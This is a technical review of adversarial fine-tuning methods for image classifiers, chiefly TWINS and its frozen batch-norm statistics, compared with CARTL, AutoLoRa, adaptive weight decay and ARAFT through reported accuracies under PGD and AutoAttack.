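Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested plain freezing on wide ResNets in *CARTL*. They trained the networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, using seven-step PGD at 8/255, then froze the early layers and fine-tuned the last few blocks on another dataset. The fine-tuning used only clean images, so it was not adversarial, and any robustness in the final network came from the checkpoint.

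Because BN statistics can drift even when the weights are frozen, Chen and colleagues compared keeping and updating them in the early layers. In the trainable blocks, they compared training and freezing the scale and shift. (Freezing the statistics there too made it hard for training to converge.)

The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-100 at 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers and GTSRB contains German traffic signs.

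| What is frozen | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10, 8 trainable blocks | CIFAR-10 → GTSRB, 6 trainable blocks | CIFAR-10 → SVHN, 6 trainable blocks | CIFAR-10 → SVHN, 5 trainable blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.17 / 14.36 | 93.02 / 30.22 | 95.29 / 3.88 | 93.47 / 4.71 |
| Early statistics | 90.86 / 14.89 | 89.29 / 32.22 | 95.24 / 9.22 | 92.92 / 12.45 |
| Later scale and shift | 90.70 / 17.41 | 92.13 / 32.22 | 95.16 / 4.90 | 93.41 / 5.64 |
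| Both | 90.84 / 18.54 | 88.94 / 34.53 | 94.86 / 11.52 | 92.10 / 14.16 |

Freezing both the normalization statistics and the scale and shift raised robust accuracy by 4.2 to 9.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Freezing the statistics mattered most on SVHN. On the traffic signs, it raised robust accuracy by 2.0 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.7, while freezing the scale and shift gave the same robust gain and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9.

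If the early layers keep both their weights and their statistics, they compute the same function as in the robust source network. New statistics change their output even if the weights stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found that recomputing statistics from clean images did not reduce robustness, but their images came from the dataset the network had trained on. The losses in *CARTL* suggest that new statistics can reduce robustness when the dataset changes.

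The full CARTL method relies more on limiting how much each layer can amplify a perturbation than on freezing BN. During fine-tuning, it divides the weights of each trainable layer by their largest singular value, which is the most that the layer can stretch a change in its input, and then multiplies them by a constant of at most 1. When CIFAR-100 networks learned CIFAR-10 with eight trainable blocks, this raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 18.54% to 29.97% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 90.92% compared with 90.82%. Both networks already had a frozen BN scale and shift. The gain in robust accuracy was 11.4 points, compared with 4.2 from freezing BN on the same transfer. Chen and colleagues reported no results under AutoAttack.

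### How TWINS combines the two sets of statistics

Liu and colleagues brought pretrained statistics into adversarial fine-tuning by giving a ResNet-50 two branches with shared weights. They started from a checkpoint trained on ImageNet against attacks of 4/255. The adaptive branch normalizes images with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, as an ordinary BN layer does in training. The frozen branch always uses the means and standard deviations stored in the checkpoint.

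Each training step starts with 128 images from the new task. PGD-10 attacks all of them at 8/255, using the adaptive branch to compute its gradients. TWINS then sends 64 of the attacked images through the adaptive branch and the other 64 through the frozen one, and adds the two losses:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{B/2} L(\theta,\mathrm{BN}_{new},x'_j,y_j)+\lambda\sum_{i=B/2+1}^{B} L(\theta,\mathrm{BN}_{pre},x'_i,y_i)$$

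Here B is the batch size and λ is the weight of the frozen branch. The shared weights θ receive gradients from both sums. Because TWINS splits the batch instead of running every image through both branches, it takes about as much time and memory as plain adversarial training.

In the first section's example, an activation of 1.8 became 1.30 with the pretrained statistics and 0.77 with the new ones. Under TWINS, the next layer receives inputs normalized both ways, so its weights cannot adapt to the new statistics alone.

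At test time, TWINS uses only the adaptive branch, with running averages collected from attacked images of the new task. The pretrained statistics therefore affect the final network only through the weights they helped to train. This avoids the main difficulty with dual BN, because the same classifier handles every image and achieves both the clean and the robust accuracy.

Unlike dual BN, TWINS trains both branches on attacked images. The version based on plain adversarial training never uses clean images, so any gain in its clean accuracy must come from a change in how the network learns from attacked ones. The attack may also be slightly weaker against the frozen branch, because PGD optimizes it against the other branch.

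Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether each branch has its own scale and shift. They write that the branches share all weights except the BN layers, which could mean that each does. *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) later describes the branches as differing only in their statistics. The experiments on dual BN showed that this distinction can matter a lot, although there each branch handled a different kind of image.

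An optional warmup changes the frozen statistics before fine-tuning begins. For one epoch, attacked images from the new task pass through the network and update the stored means and deviations with a momentum of 0.1, which in the usual convention means that each batch replaces a tenth of the stored value. Even CUB200, the smallest of the five main datasets, has 47 batches, after which less than 1% of the ImageNet value remains (0.9⁴⁷ is about 0.007). After warmup, the frozen branch therefore mostly holds statistics of the pretrained network's responses to the new images.

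### Accuracy on five datasets

Liu and colleagues compared TWINS with plain adversarial training and with TRADES, starting every run from the same robust checkpoint. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10 and AutoAttack, both at 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 89.77 / 52.24 / 48.46 | 69.48 / 28.52 / 23.47 | 75.90 / 48.37 / 43.85 | 65.74 / 26.60 / 22.82 | 60.09 / 19.80 / 12.30 |
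| With TWINS | 91.24 / 52.73 / 49.81 | 70.72 / 31.08 / 26.73 | 76.86 / 48.40 / 43.69 | 68.09 / 29.24 / 22.33 | 64.98 / 20.58 / 14.37 |
| With TWINS and warmup | 91.95 / 52.46 / 49.02 | 72.12 / 29.12 / 25.72 | 77.35 / 49.13 / 43.92 | 67.64 / 27.67 / 23.58 | 66.12 / 19.48 / 13.80 |
| TRADES | 87.06 / 54.04 / 50.31 | 62.76 / 32.20 / 26.40 | 69.70 / 47.28 / 43.39 | 58.92 / 27.87 / 22.21 | 59.99 / 21.36 / 12.05 |
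| TRADES with TWINS | 86.61 / 56.23 / 51.71 | 66.72 / 33.51 / 28.29 | 71.12 / 47.31 / 41.77 | 60.72 / 27.05 / 22.68 | 60.58 / 19.93 / 13.36 |
| TRADES with TWINS and warmup | 86.60 / 55.81 / 51.10 | 65.91 / 33.48 / 28.30 | 73.39 / 48.53 / 43.55 | 61.05 / 26.68 / 21.92 | 63.96 / 19.46 / 10.94 |

The next table shows the changes averaged over the five datasets. The paper reports the clean and AutoAttack averages for the versions without warmup, and the other averages were calculated from its results.

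| Change from the same training without TWINS | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial, TWINS | +2.18 | +1.30 | +1.21 |
| Plain adversarial, TWINS and warmup | +2.84 | +0.47 | +1.03 |
| TRADES, TWINS | +1.46 | +0.26 | +0.69 |
| TRADES, TWINS and warmup | +2.50 | +0.24 | +0.29 |

With plain adversarial training, TWINS raised clean accuracy on every dataset, by between 1.0 points and 4.9 points (on Stanford Dogs). With TRADES, TWINS raised clean accuracy on four datasets and lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10.

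Warmup increased the average clean gain and reduced the average robust gain, and Liu and colleagues regard it as a way to trade one for the other. The clean gain doesn't seem to depend on keeping the exact ImageNet values, since warmup replaces nearly all of them.

On CUB200 with plain adversarial training, TWINS gained 2.64 points under PGD-10 but lost 0.49 under AutoAttack. A developer who tested only with PGD-10 would have counted CUB200 among TWINS's best results.

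The choice of loss affects clean accuracy more than TWINS does. Averaged over the five datasets, TWINS with plain adversarial training has 5.2 points more clean accuracy than TWINS with TRADES, and only 0.2 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. Compared with TRADES without TWINS, it has 6.7 points more clean accuracy and 0.5 points more accuracy under AutoAttack.

### What remains over three runs

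The results above come from the more robust of two runs for each method. An appendix gives averages over three runs for plain adversarial training and for TWINS without warmup, and the gain in robustness is smaller in these averages.

| Dataset | Clean, plain | Clean, TWINS | Change | AutoAttack, plain | AutoAttack, TWINS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.81 | 91.56 | +1.75 | 47.56 | 48.99 | +1.43 |
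| CIFAR-100 | 69.02 | 70.95 | +1.93 | 24.93 | 26.06 | +1.13 |
| Caltech-256 | 75.31 | 76.92 | +1.61 | 43.39 | 42.43 | −0.96 |
| CUB200 | 65.51 | 67.89 | +2.38 | 23.25 | 21.89 | −1.36 |
| Stanford Dogs | 59.50 | 65.25 | +5.75 | 11.90 | 13.95 | +2.05 |

The average clean gain is (1.75 + 1.93 + 1.61 + 2.38 + 5.75)/5 = 2.68 points, half a point more than the headline figure. The average robust gain is (1.43 + 1.13 − 0.96 − 1.36 + 2.05)/5 = 0.46 points, compared with 1.21 in the headline.

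Most of the difference comes from CIFAR-100, where the gain under AutoAttack falls from 3.26 points to 1.13. The headline comparison used a baseline run with 23.47% robust accuracy, about 1.5 points below the three-run average. A score that low is odd for the more robust of two runs, but it could happen if Liu and colleagues chose the run by its accuracy under PGD-10.

They also report standard deviations, which we can use to estimate how much of each change is due to chance. Every gain in clean accuracy is more than three times its standard error (the typical random error in a difference between two averages). For robust accuracy, only the gain on Stanford Dogs and the loss on CUB200 are clearly larger than chance would explain, each at about four times its standard error. The other three changes are less than twice theirs. The average robust gain of 0.46 points has a standard error of about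 0.3 points, so the true gain could easily be zero or one point.

Liu and colleagues describe the improvement as significant in most cases, which is fair for clean accuracy but overstates the gain in robustness. On the two datasets where robust accuracy fell, clean accuracy rose, so TWINS traded robustness for clean accuracy on those datasets instead of improving both.

The sixth dataset, DTD, contains only close-up images of textures, such as woven or cracked surfaces, so it tests whether pretrained statistics still help when the new images look very different from ImageNet. TWINS had 57.39% clean accuracy and 21.54% robust accuracy on DTD, compared with 55.96% and 21.17% for plain adversarial training. The 1.4-point gain in clean accuracy is similar to the gains on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, but the 0.4-point gain in robust accuracy is within the usual variation between runs.

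### How much the settings matter

TWINS tolerates a wide range of weights for the frozen branch but fails completely if the weight is too large. Liu and colleagues varied λ on CIFAR-10:

| Frozen-branch weight λ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.18 | 91.56 | 91.24 | 90.46 | 10.0 |
| AutoAttack | 49.11 | 48.51 | 49.8 | 48.51 | 10.0 |

With λ between 0.1 and 3, clean accuracy was always higher than plain adversarial training's 89.77%, and robust accuracy was never lower. With λ = 10, the network did no better than guessing among ten classes. This failure may be due to the size of the loss rather than the pretrained statistics. The two losses are added, not averaged, so raising λ from 1 to 10 also makes the total loss several times larger, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate. Dividing the loss by 1 + λ would separate the two explanations,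 but Liu and colleagues report no such test.

Weight decay also affects how much TWINS improves robust accuracy. The main CIFAR-100 result used a weight decay of 0.0001. Of the four values tested, this gave plain adversarial training its lowest accuracy under AutoAttack. With 0.001, both methods had 26.69% robust accuracy, but TWINS still had higher clean accuracy, at 70.74% compared with 67.92% for plain training.

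The same unusually weak baseline affects the comparison of checkpoints. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 from checkpoints pretrained against attacks of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The gains in clean accuracy were 3.1, 3.4, 1.2 and 2.7 points respectively, and the gains under AutoAttack were 1.2, 0.8, 3.3 and 0.9. The main experiments used the 4/255 checkpoint. For the other three, the gain under AutoAttack was about one point, which agrees with the three-run average.

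In another test, they fixed the network's weights, updated its BN statistics and trained only a new output layer. Training on attacked Caltech-256 images gave 78.97% clean accuracy, about three points higher than full adversarial fine-tuning, but only 36.17% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 48.37% for full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 79.48% and PGD-10 accuracy was 12.46%, both lower than with full fine-tuning. Training the output layer on clean CIFAR-10 images gave 92.11% clean accuracy but only 0.67% robust accuracy.

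Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that robust pretrained features give high clean accuracy but low robust accuracy, which would explain why warmup mainly helps clean accuracy. For adversarial training, only the Caltech-256 result fits the claim about high clean accuracy. The experiment also lacks a version that kept the ImageNet statistics, so it can't show what updating them changed. It does show that a new output layer and new statistics are far from enough to make the network robust on the new task.

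### AutoLoRa and an independent rerun

The best independent evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who used TWINS as a baseline for their own method. They ran it on two robust ImageNet networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and averaged the results over three runs. Their version of TWINS builds on a TRADES-style loss, so the table compares it with TRADES rather than plain adversarial training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

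| Dataset | ResNet-18, TRADES | ResNet-18, TWINS | ResNet-18, AutoLoRa | ResNet-50, TRADES | ResNet-50, TWINS | ResNet-50, AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.51 / 47.52 | 85.27 / 47.89 | 84.20 / 48.95 | 86.33 / 51.67 | 86.50 / 51.73 | 86.93 / 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.55 / 24.07 | 63.03 / 25.45 | 62.10 / 27.48 | 63.25 / 28.26 | 65.52 / 28.37 | 66.20 / 29.50 |
| DTD | 47.86 / 20.37 | 49.07 / 20.87 | 48.72 / 21.91 | 52.99 / 23.35 | 54.22 / 23.88 | 53.35 / 25.59 |
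| Stanford Dogs | 47.23 / 8.14 | 48.73 / 9.35 | 48.57 / 10.75 | 62.68 / 12.73 | 63.64 / 14.41 | 62.33 / 17.44 |
| CUB200 | 47.88 / 15.66 | 51.62 / 15.95 | 51.00 / 16.62 | 57.27 / 23.09 | 63.58 / 23.71 | 62.78 / 24.40 |
| Caltech-256 | 61.85 / 38.17 | 65.22 / 38.23 | 64.16 / 39.00 | 66.78 / 42.17 | 69.41 / 42.27 | 69.85 / 42.63 |

TWINS improved both clean and robust accuracy in all twelve comparisons. Clean accuracy rose by an average of 3.0 points for ResNet-18 and 2.3 points for ResNet-50, while robust accuracy rose by 0.6 and 0.5 points. These gains agree well with the three-run averages from the original paper, even though the training loss is different.

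The rerun supports the gain in clean accuracy more strongly than the gain in robust accuracy. Six of the twelve robust gains are below half a point, and the significance tests compare AutoLoRa with each baseline, not TWINS with TRADES. Xu and colleagues also chose the epoch with the best PGD-10 accuracy on the test images, which makes every method look slightly more robust than it would on new data.

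Their reruns used the settings that Liu and colleagues had found by searching, so TWINS and TRADES often had different learning rates. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 0.01 for TWINS and 0.001 for TRADES. When both used 0.001 on the robust ResNet-18, TWINS had 61.54% clean and 23.51% robust accuracy, compared with 58.55% and 24.07% for TRADES. The clean gain was still 3.0 points, but the robust gain became a loss of 0.6. Part of the benefit may therefore be that TWINS can train at a higher learning rate. At 0.03, however, its accuracy collapsed to 1%, the same as guessing among 100 classes. The failure with λ = 10 was similar, and overly large updates may have caused both.

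AutoLoRa also uses an extra branch during training and discards it afterwards, but the branch doesn't hold pretrained statistics. Xu and colleagues had found that the clean and adversarial terms in the loss often pull the shared weights in very different directions, and that TWINS reduces this conflict only partly. They therefore send clean images through a copy of the network with a small trainable LoRA update:

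$$\lambda_1 L(\bar\theta+BA,x,y)+(1-\lambda_1)L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x'),f_{\bar\theta+BA}(x)\big)$$

The bar over θ means that the clean term updates only the matrices A and B and the shared output layer, not the main pretrained layers. The main layers learn from attacked images and from the LoRA branch's predictions on the clean versions. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ depend on the LoRA branch's accuracy on clean training images. As accuracy rises, weight shifts from the clean term to the adversarial ones. At 60% accuracy, for instance, λ₁ is 0.4 and λ₂ is 3.6.

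On average, AutoLoRa's accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.2 points higher than TWINS's with either network. Its clean accuracy was 0.7 points lower with ResNet-18 and 0.2 points lower with ResNet-50. TWINS is therefore slightly better for a developer who mainly wants clean accuracy, though AutoLoRa keeps most of TWINS's gain over TRADES and needs less tuning.

AutoLoRa also adjusts its learning rate automatically, but this doesn't seem to explain its extra robustness. When Xu and colleagues added the same scheduler to TWINS on four datasets, accuracy under PGD-10 fell slightly on three and by 1.3 points on DTD.

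No one appears to have independently rerun TWINS with plain adversarial training, the version with the best overall results in the original paper. There also appear to be no reruns of TWINS from 2025 or 2026.

### Starting from a standard checkpoint

Liu and colleagues did not try TWINS on a network with standard pretraining, because they considered robust pretraining essential. Ngnawé and colleagues cite this as one reason developers lacked a method for the ordinary checkpoints most of them use. However, Xu and colleagues had included a standard ResNet-18 in a comparison of pretraining strengths. The table lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255.

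| Attack limit in pretraining | CIFAR-100, TRADES | CIFAR-100, TWINS | DTD, TRADES | DTD, TWINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 30.62 / 13.33 | 57.16 / 26.24 | 23.94 / 7.23 | 25.70 / 8.72 |
| 1/255 | 55.37 / 26.33 | 60.06 / 27.67 | 47.13 / 23.62 | 45.48 / 20.32 |
| 2/255 | 57.03 / 28.28 | 61.88 / 28.33 | 48.78 / 25.32 | 49.52 / 24.15 |
| 4/255 | 58.55 / 30.08 | 63.03 / 30.37 | 47.86 / 23.49 | 49.07 / 24.87 |
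| 8/255 | 59.78 / 31.44 | 62.51 / 31.83 | 47.39 / 25.48 | 47.73 / 25.16 |

When fine-tuning started from the standard checkpoint, TWINS nearly doubled both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy reached 57.16%, less than six points below its result from the 4/255 checkpoint. On DTD, TWINS gained less than two points on either measure, and both methods remained far behind their results from robust checkpoints.

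The pretrained statistics probably account for only part of the large gain on CIFAR-100. If these runs used the same settings as the main experiments, TWINS had ten times the learning rate of TRADES on CIFAR-100 but one tenth the learning rate of TRADES on DTD. A low learning rate could worsen the delay that Ngnawé and colleagues observed when standard checkpoints face full-strength attacks, and TRADES had the low rate on CIFAR-100, where it did badly.

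The DTD results also show that the benefit of TWINS depends on the checkpoint. Starting from the 4/255 checkpoint, which both papers used for their main results, TWINS was more accurate than TRADES both on clean images and under PGD-10. From the 1/255 checkpoint, it was 1.7 points worse on clean images and 3.3 points worse under PGD-10. From the other two robust checkpoints, it gained a little clean accuracy but lost some robustness.

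For a standard checkpoint, the natural comparison for TWINS would now be Ngnawé and colleagues' gradual attack schedule, which needs no pretrained statistics. Their experiments compare the schedule with fixed-strength attacks and don't include TWINS, so it is unknown whether TWINS would add any benefit once the delay is gone.

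## Does TWINS work by holding the network near its starting point?

TWINS does not keep the weights near the checkpoint. On all three datasets where Liu and colleagues measured the distance, the weights moved further under TWINS than under plain adversarial training. The gain in robust accuracy seems to come largely from changes in how the network learns, such as the higher learning rate that TWINS sometimes uses. The gain in clean accuracy is harder to explain this way, because it persists where TWINS had a lower learning rate and where plain adversarial training had a better weight decay.

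### Retention and optimization

Liu and colleagues give two explanations for why TWINS works. The first is retention: a robust checkpoint's means and standard deviations hold information from robust pretraining, and training through the frozen branch carries that information into the new task. If this is right, arbitrary fixed numbers should work worse than the pretrained statistics, and more robust checkpoints should probably give larger gains.

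The other explanation is that TWINS improves optimization. Fixed statistics change the gradients, which Liu and colleagues say raises the effective learning rate without making training unstable. The network then escapes a poor starting point faster and overfits less. If this explains the whole benefit, fixed values unrelated to pretraining should also help, and plain adversarial training should match TWINS once its learning rate and weight decay are well chosen.

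### How fixed statistics change the gradients

When a BN layer uses batch statistics, multiplying the weights w that feed a channel by a positive number c leaves the loss unchanged, so L(cw) = L(w). Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

$$\nabla L(cw)=\frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w)$$

Setting c = 1/‖w‖ gives the relation from the first section, in which the gradient's length is inversely proportional to the length of the weights. Differentiating with respect to c instead shows that the gradient is always perpendicular to w. A gradient step therefore turns the weight vector, by an angle of about

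$$\frac{\eta\,\|\nabla_w L\|}{\|w\|}=\frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}\,\|\nabla_u L\|$$

where η is the learning rate and u is the direction of w. The factor η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) expresses the same result in terms of the starting weights: multiplying them by C is equivalent to dividing their learning rate by C².

Suppose the weights are (3, 4), which have length 5, and the gradient has length 0.2. With a learning rate of 1, one step turns the weights by about 2.3 degrees. If the weights double to (6, 8), the gradient's length falls to 0.1 and the step turns them by only 0.6 degrees, a quarter as far. If the weights halve instead, the gradient doubles. Weight decay can therefore enlarge the gradient by shrinking the weights, even if turning them by a given small angle would reduce the loss no more than before.

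With fixed statistics, the length of the weights affects the layer's output. In the first section's example, doubling the weights changed the output from 1.30 to 3.10. Suppose this output z feeds directly into a two-class loss. If a higher z favors the correct class, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), and doubling the weights reduces the gradient to about a fifth. If a lower z favors the correct class, the loss is log(1 + e^z), and the gradient grows by about 22%. The change in the gradient depends on whether the longer weights improve or worsen the prediction, so no fixed rule links the gradient's size to the length of the weights.

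TWINS only weakens this link, because half the images still pass through a branch that uses batch statistics. The frozen branch can also provide limited retention, mainly of the weights' length rather than their direction, since its outputs change when the weights grow or shrink. If each branch has its own learned scale, even this effect is weak, because the scale can compensate for changes in length.

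### Is the effect of weight decay large enough?

Weight decay has a large effect on the effective learning rate in long training runs. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that without weight decay, the effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs. *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization* (2021) explains that this happens because a step perpendicular to the weights always lengthens them. With weight decay, the effective rate stayed roughly constant between scheduled drops, which accounted for nearly all of weight decay's benefit in networks with BN. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) describes a related result, that an exponentially increasing learning rate can replace weight decay for weights of this kind.

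Fine-tuning may be too short for weight decay to matter as much. Sixty epochs on CIFAR-100 in batches of 128 take about 23,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0001, each step shrinks the weights by one part in a million, or about 2% over the whole run. That raises the effective learning rate by about 5%. With momentum of 0.9, a common setting, the weights would shrink about ten times faster, and the effective rate would rise by about 60%. Scheduled drops in the learning rate would make both increases smaller. Both are small compared with the tenfold differences in learning rate between some of the TWINS runs and their baselines.

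### Do the gains follow the learning rate?

The learning rates that Xu and colleagues chose offer a partial test. TWINS used a higher learning rate than TRADES on two datasets, the same rate on two and a lower rate on two. The table shows the average gain from TWINS in each group, across ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

| Learning rate of TWINS compared with TRADES | Datasets | Clean gain | AutoAttack gain |
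|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 times higher | CIFAR-100, Stanford Dogs | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| Equal | CIFAR-10, CUB200 | +3.5 | +0.3 |
| About 3 to 10 times lower | Caltech-256, DTD | +2.1 | +0.3 |

The gain under AutoAttack is more than three times as large on datasets where TWINS had the higher learning rate, but the gain in clean accuracy doesn't follow this pattern. With only two datasets in each group, the differences could be due to the datasets. Still, the results agree with the separate CIFAR-100 test at equal learning rates, where TWINS improved clean accuracy but not robust accuracy.

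TWINS adds the losses from its two branches, so its step size can differ from another method's even at the same learning rate. In Xu and colleagues' formula, the combined loss has twice the usual weight on CIFAR-10 and four times the usual weight on CUB200. Even after adjusting for this, the nominal step size was smaller for TWINS than for TRADES on Caltech-256 and DTD, yet clean accuracy rose on both. A higher learning rate alone therefore can't explain the gain in clean accuracy.

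The frozen branch could still improve the direction of the steps, since TWINS partly reduces the conflict that Xu and colleagues found between the clean and adversarial loss terms. Reducing that conflict might help clean accuracy, but it can't explain the gain over plain adversarial training, whose loss has no clean term.

### Does better weight decay close the gap?

On CIFAR-100, tuning weight decay closes the gap in robust accuracy between plain training and TWINS but widens the gap in clean accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 increased plain training's accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.2 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.6 points. TWINS hardly changed, which fits the idea that fixed statistics make training less sensitive to weight decay. Part of the improvement in plain training is probably luck, because its run at 0.0001 was unusually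 weak.

Plain training is sensitive to weight decay outside fine-tuning too. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) trained a wide ResNet with different weight decays and found that 0.0001 and 0.0002 gave about the same clean accuracy as 0.0005 but lower robust accuracy. A comparison that uses 0.0001 can therefore understate how robust plain training can be.

Even a careful search over fixed weight decays may underestimate plain adversarial training. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, adjusted the decay at every step:

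$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{awd}\,\frac{\|\nabla_w L\|}{\|w\|}$$

Here λ_awd is a constant that sets the balance between weight decay and the loss gradient. When the loss gradient is large relative to the weights, weight decay becomes stronger. They trained networks from scratch with seven-step PGD and compared this rule with the best fixed decay they could find, for which they tried up to twice as many values. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

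| Dataset | Best fixed decay | Adaptive decay |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.31 / 45.19 | 87.08 / 50.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.15 / 22.53 | 61.39 / 27.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.87 / 16.73 | 48.46 / 19.74 |

Both accuracies rose even though these networks had no pretrained state to retain. On CIFAR-10, the norm of the final weights was a fifth of what it was with the fixed decay. If the same ratio held for the weights before BN layers, their effective learning rate would be about 25 times higher at the same nominal rate. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the gains to a better balance between weight decay and the adversarial loss, but they do not test the effective learning rate separately.

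Adaptive decay might add less in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, because a robust checkpoint already provides some of the same benefit. It would still be a stronger baseline for TWINS than a search over four fixed decay values.

### Robust overfitting

TWINS reduces robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training even as the network fits its training images better. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 2.43 points from the best epoch to the last with plain adversarial training, but by 0.83 points with TWINS. A developer can avoid either drop by keeping the checkpoint from the best epoch, so this benefit matters more to someone who trains for a fixed number of epochs.

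Rice and colleagues found that robust test error falls briefly after the first drop in the learning rate and then rises. Smoother schedules did not prevent this, and they reached a lower best robust accuracy than sudden drops did. Ghiasi and colleagues found that a small weight decay led to overfitting, while a large one prevented it but kept the network from fitting even the training images.

The smaller fall under TWINS therefore fits the optimization explanation, but it also fits retention, because pretrained features might keep the network from relying on accidental patterns in the new dataset. TWINS may also add noise to training, because each image passes through one of two differently normalized versions of the network. This makes it harder for the shared weights to memorize the training images, which would reduce overfitting regardless of what the frozen statistics contain.

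### Do the pretrained values matter?

Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing every pretrained mean in the frozen branch with 0 and every standard deviation with 1. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary TWINS but in some cases still higher than with plain adversarial training. Those cases support the optimization explanation, because the replacement values contain no information about ImageNet or robust pretraining.

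The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence for retention than it seems. Setting the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 stops the branch from normalizing its inputs. If a channel's activations have a standard deviation of 2, the layer's output is twice as large as it would be with normalization. Three such layers in a row could make the signal eight times too large. This distortion might lower accuracy even if the pretrained statistics held no useful information about robustness.

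A fairer test would use fixed statistics that fit the network but do not come from ImageNet. The warmup version of TWINS is close to this test, and its average gain was larger in clean accuracy but smaller in robust accuracy. This suggests that fixed statistics need to suit the pretrained weights but do not have to come from the pretraining images. The statistics still depend on the checkpoint because they are computed from activations that its weights produced.

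The gains also don't grow with the checkpoint's robustness. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, the standard checkpoint gave by far the largest gain. Even if a high learning rate inflated that gain, it is hard to attribute to robustness carried over from pretraining, because the checkpoint had not been adversarially pretrained.

### What about the case for staying close?

The distance measurements for TWINS seem to contradict Dong and colleagues, who argue that a language model forgets useful features as its weights move away from the checkpoint. But weight distance is only a rough measure of forgetting. The weight penalty Dong and colleagues tested as a baseline restored almost no clean accuracy, and Wang and colleagues usually lost some clean accuracy when they held 95% of the weights fixed.

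Anchoring a model's outputs has worked better in some settings. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, studied SuperVLAD and BoQ, which work out where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar image in a database of known locations. Both models use a vision transformer with standard pretraining. An attack of 1/255 left at most 0.2% of photographs with a correct top match.

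Their method, ARAFT, adds a penalty to adversarial fine-tuning:

$$\lambda_{anc}\,\|f_\theta(x')-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The penalty pulls the current model's output for an attacked photograph towards the original model's output for the clean one, but lets the weights change. Kira and colleagues allowed clean accuracy on validation images to fall by at most five points. Within that limit, ARAFT raised the average accuracy under attacks of 2/255 and 4/255 from zero to 47.3% for SuperVLAD and 55.3% for BoQ. Adversarial training without the penalty produced no usable model within the limit.

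Without the limit, ARAFT matched the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training on the test sets at 2/255, and its clean accuracy was about ten points higher. At 4/255, its robust accuracy was six to nine points lower. Plain adversarial training also used a different ranking loss, so the anchor may not explain the whole difference. On two test sets with large changes in conditions, ARAFT still lost up to 24 points of clean accuracy.

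By contrast, the feature penalty that Liu and colleagues tried before TWINS improved neither clean nor robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues started from a robust checkpoint, gave the attacked image to both networks and fine-tuned one of them on a new task. The models that Kira and colleagues used could already recognize places, and further training on clean photographs never improved SuperVLAD's validation accuracy. In terms of the quadratic example, SuperVLAD's clean optimum was probably at or near its checkpoint, so a pull back towards it was likely to help. A network that has to learn dog breeds or bird species usually needs to move away from its checkpoint to become accurate even on clean images.

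### What the existing data can separate

Differences in the starting checkpoint are the easiest to study with existing results, because Xu and colleagues varied the strength of pretraining while using the same kind of network. However, they measured accuracy, not weight movement. The same nominal learning rate can also have different effects when training starts from different checkpoints. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) found that after one kind of pretraining, some groups of weights had a much higher effective learning rate than others because their norms differed.

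The effect of architecture can't be separated from the effect of the anchor. Dong and colleagues tested weight penalties on BERT and RoBERTa, which have no stored statistics for TWINS to freeze, while the TWINS experiments used ResNets and did not include a weight penalty. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers 40 pretrained networks but tests neither TWINS nor a distance penalty, so it can't separate the two effects either.

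Distance also means different things in these networks. Batch normalization cancels the effect of a change in the length of each channel's weights, but *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) notes that layer normalization does so only if a layer's whole weight matrix grows by the same factor. Some of the extra movement under TWINS could therefore be a change in length that matters little at test time, when the network uses only the adaptive branch. Measuring the angle between each channel's pretrained and final weights would show whether this is so, and would need no new training if the final weights from the original experiments still exist.

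### The missing control

No published experiment appears to compare TWINS with plain adversarial training at the same effective learning rate, or to add a distance penalty to TWINS. Both tests should start from the same robust ResNet-50 and use the same attack and number of epochs.

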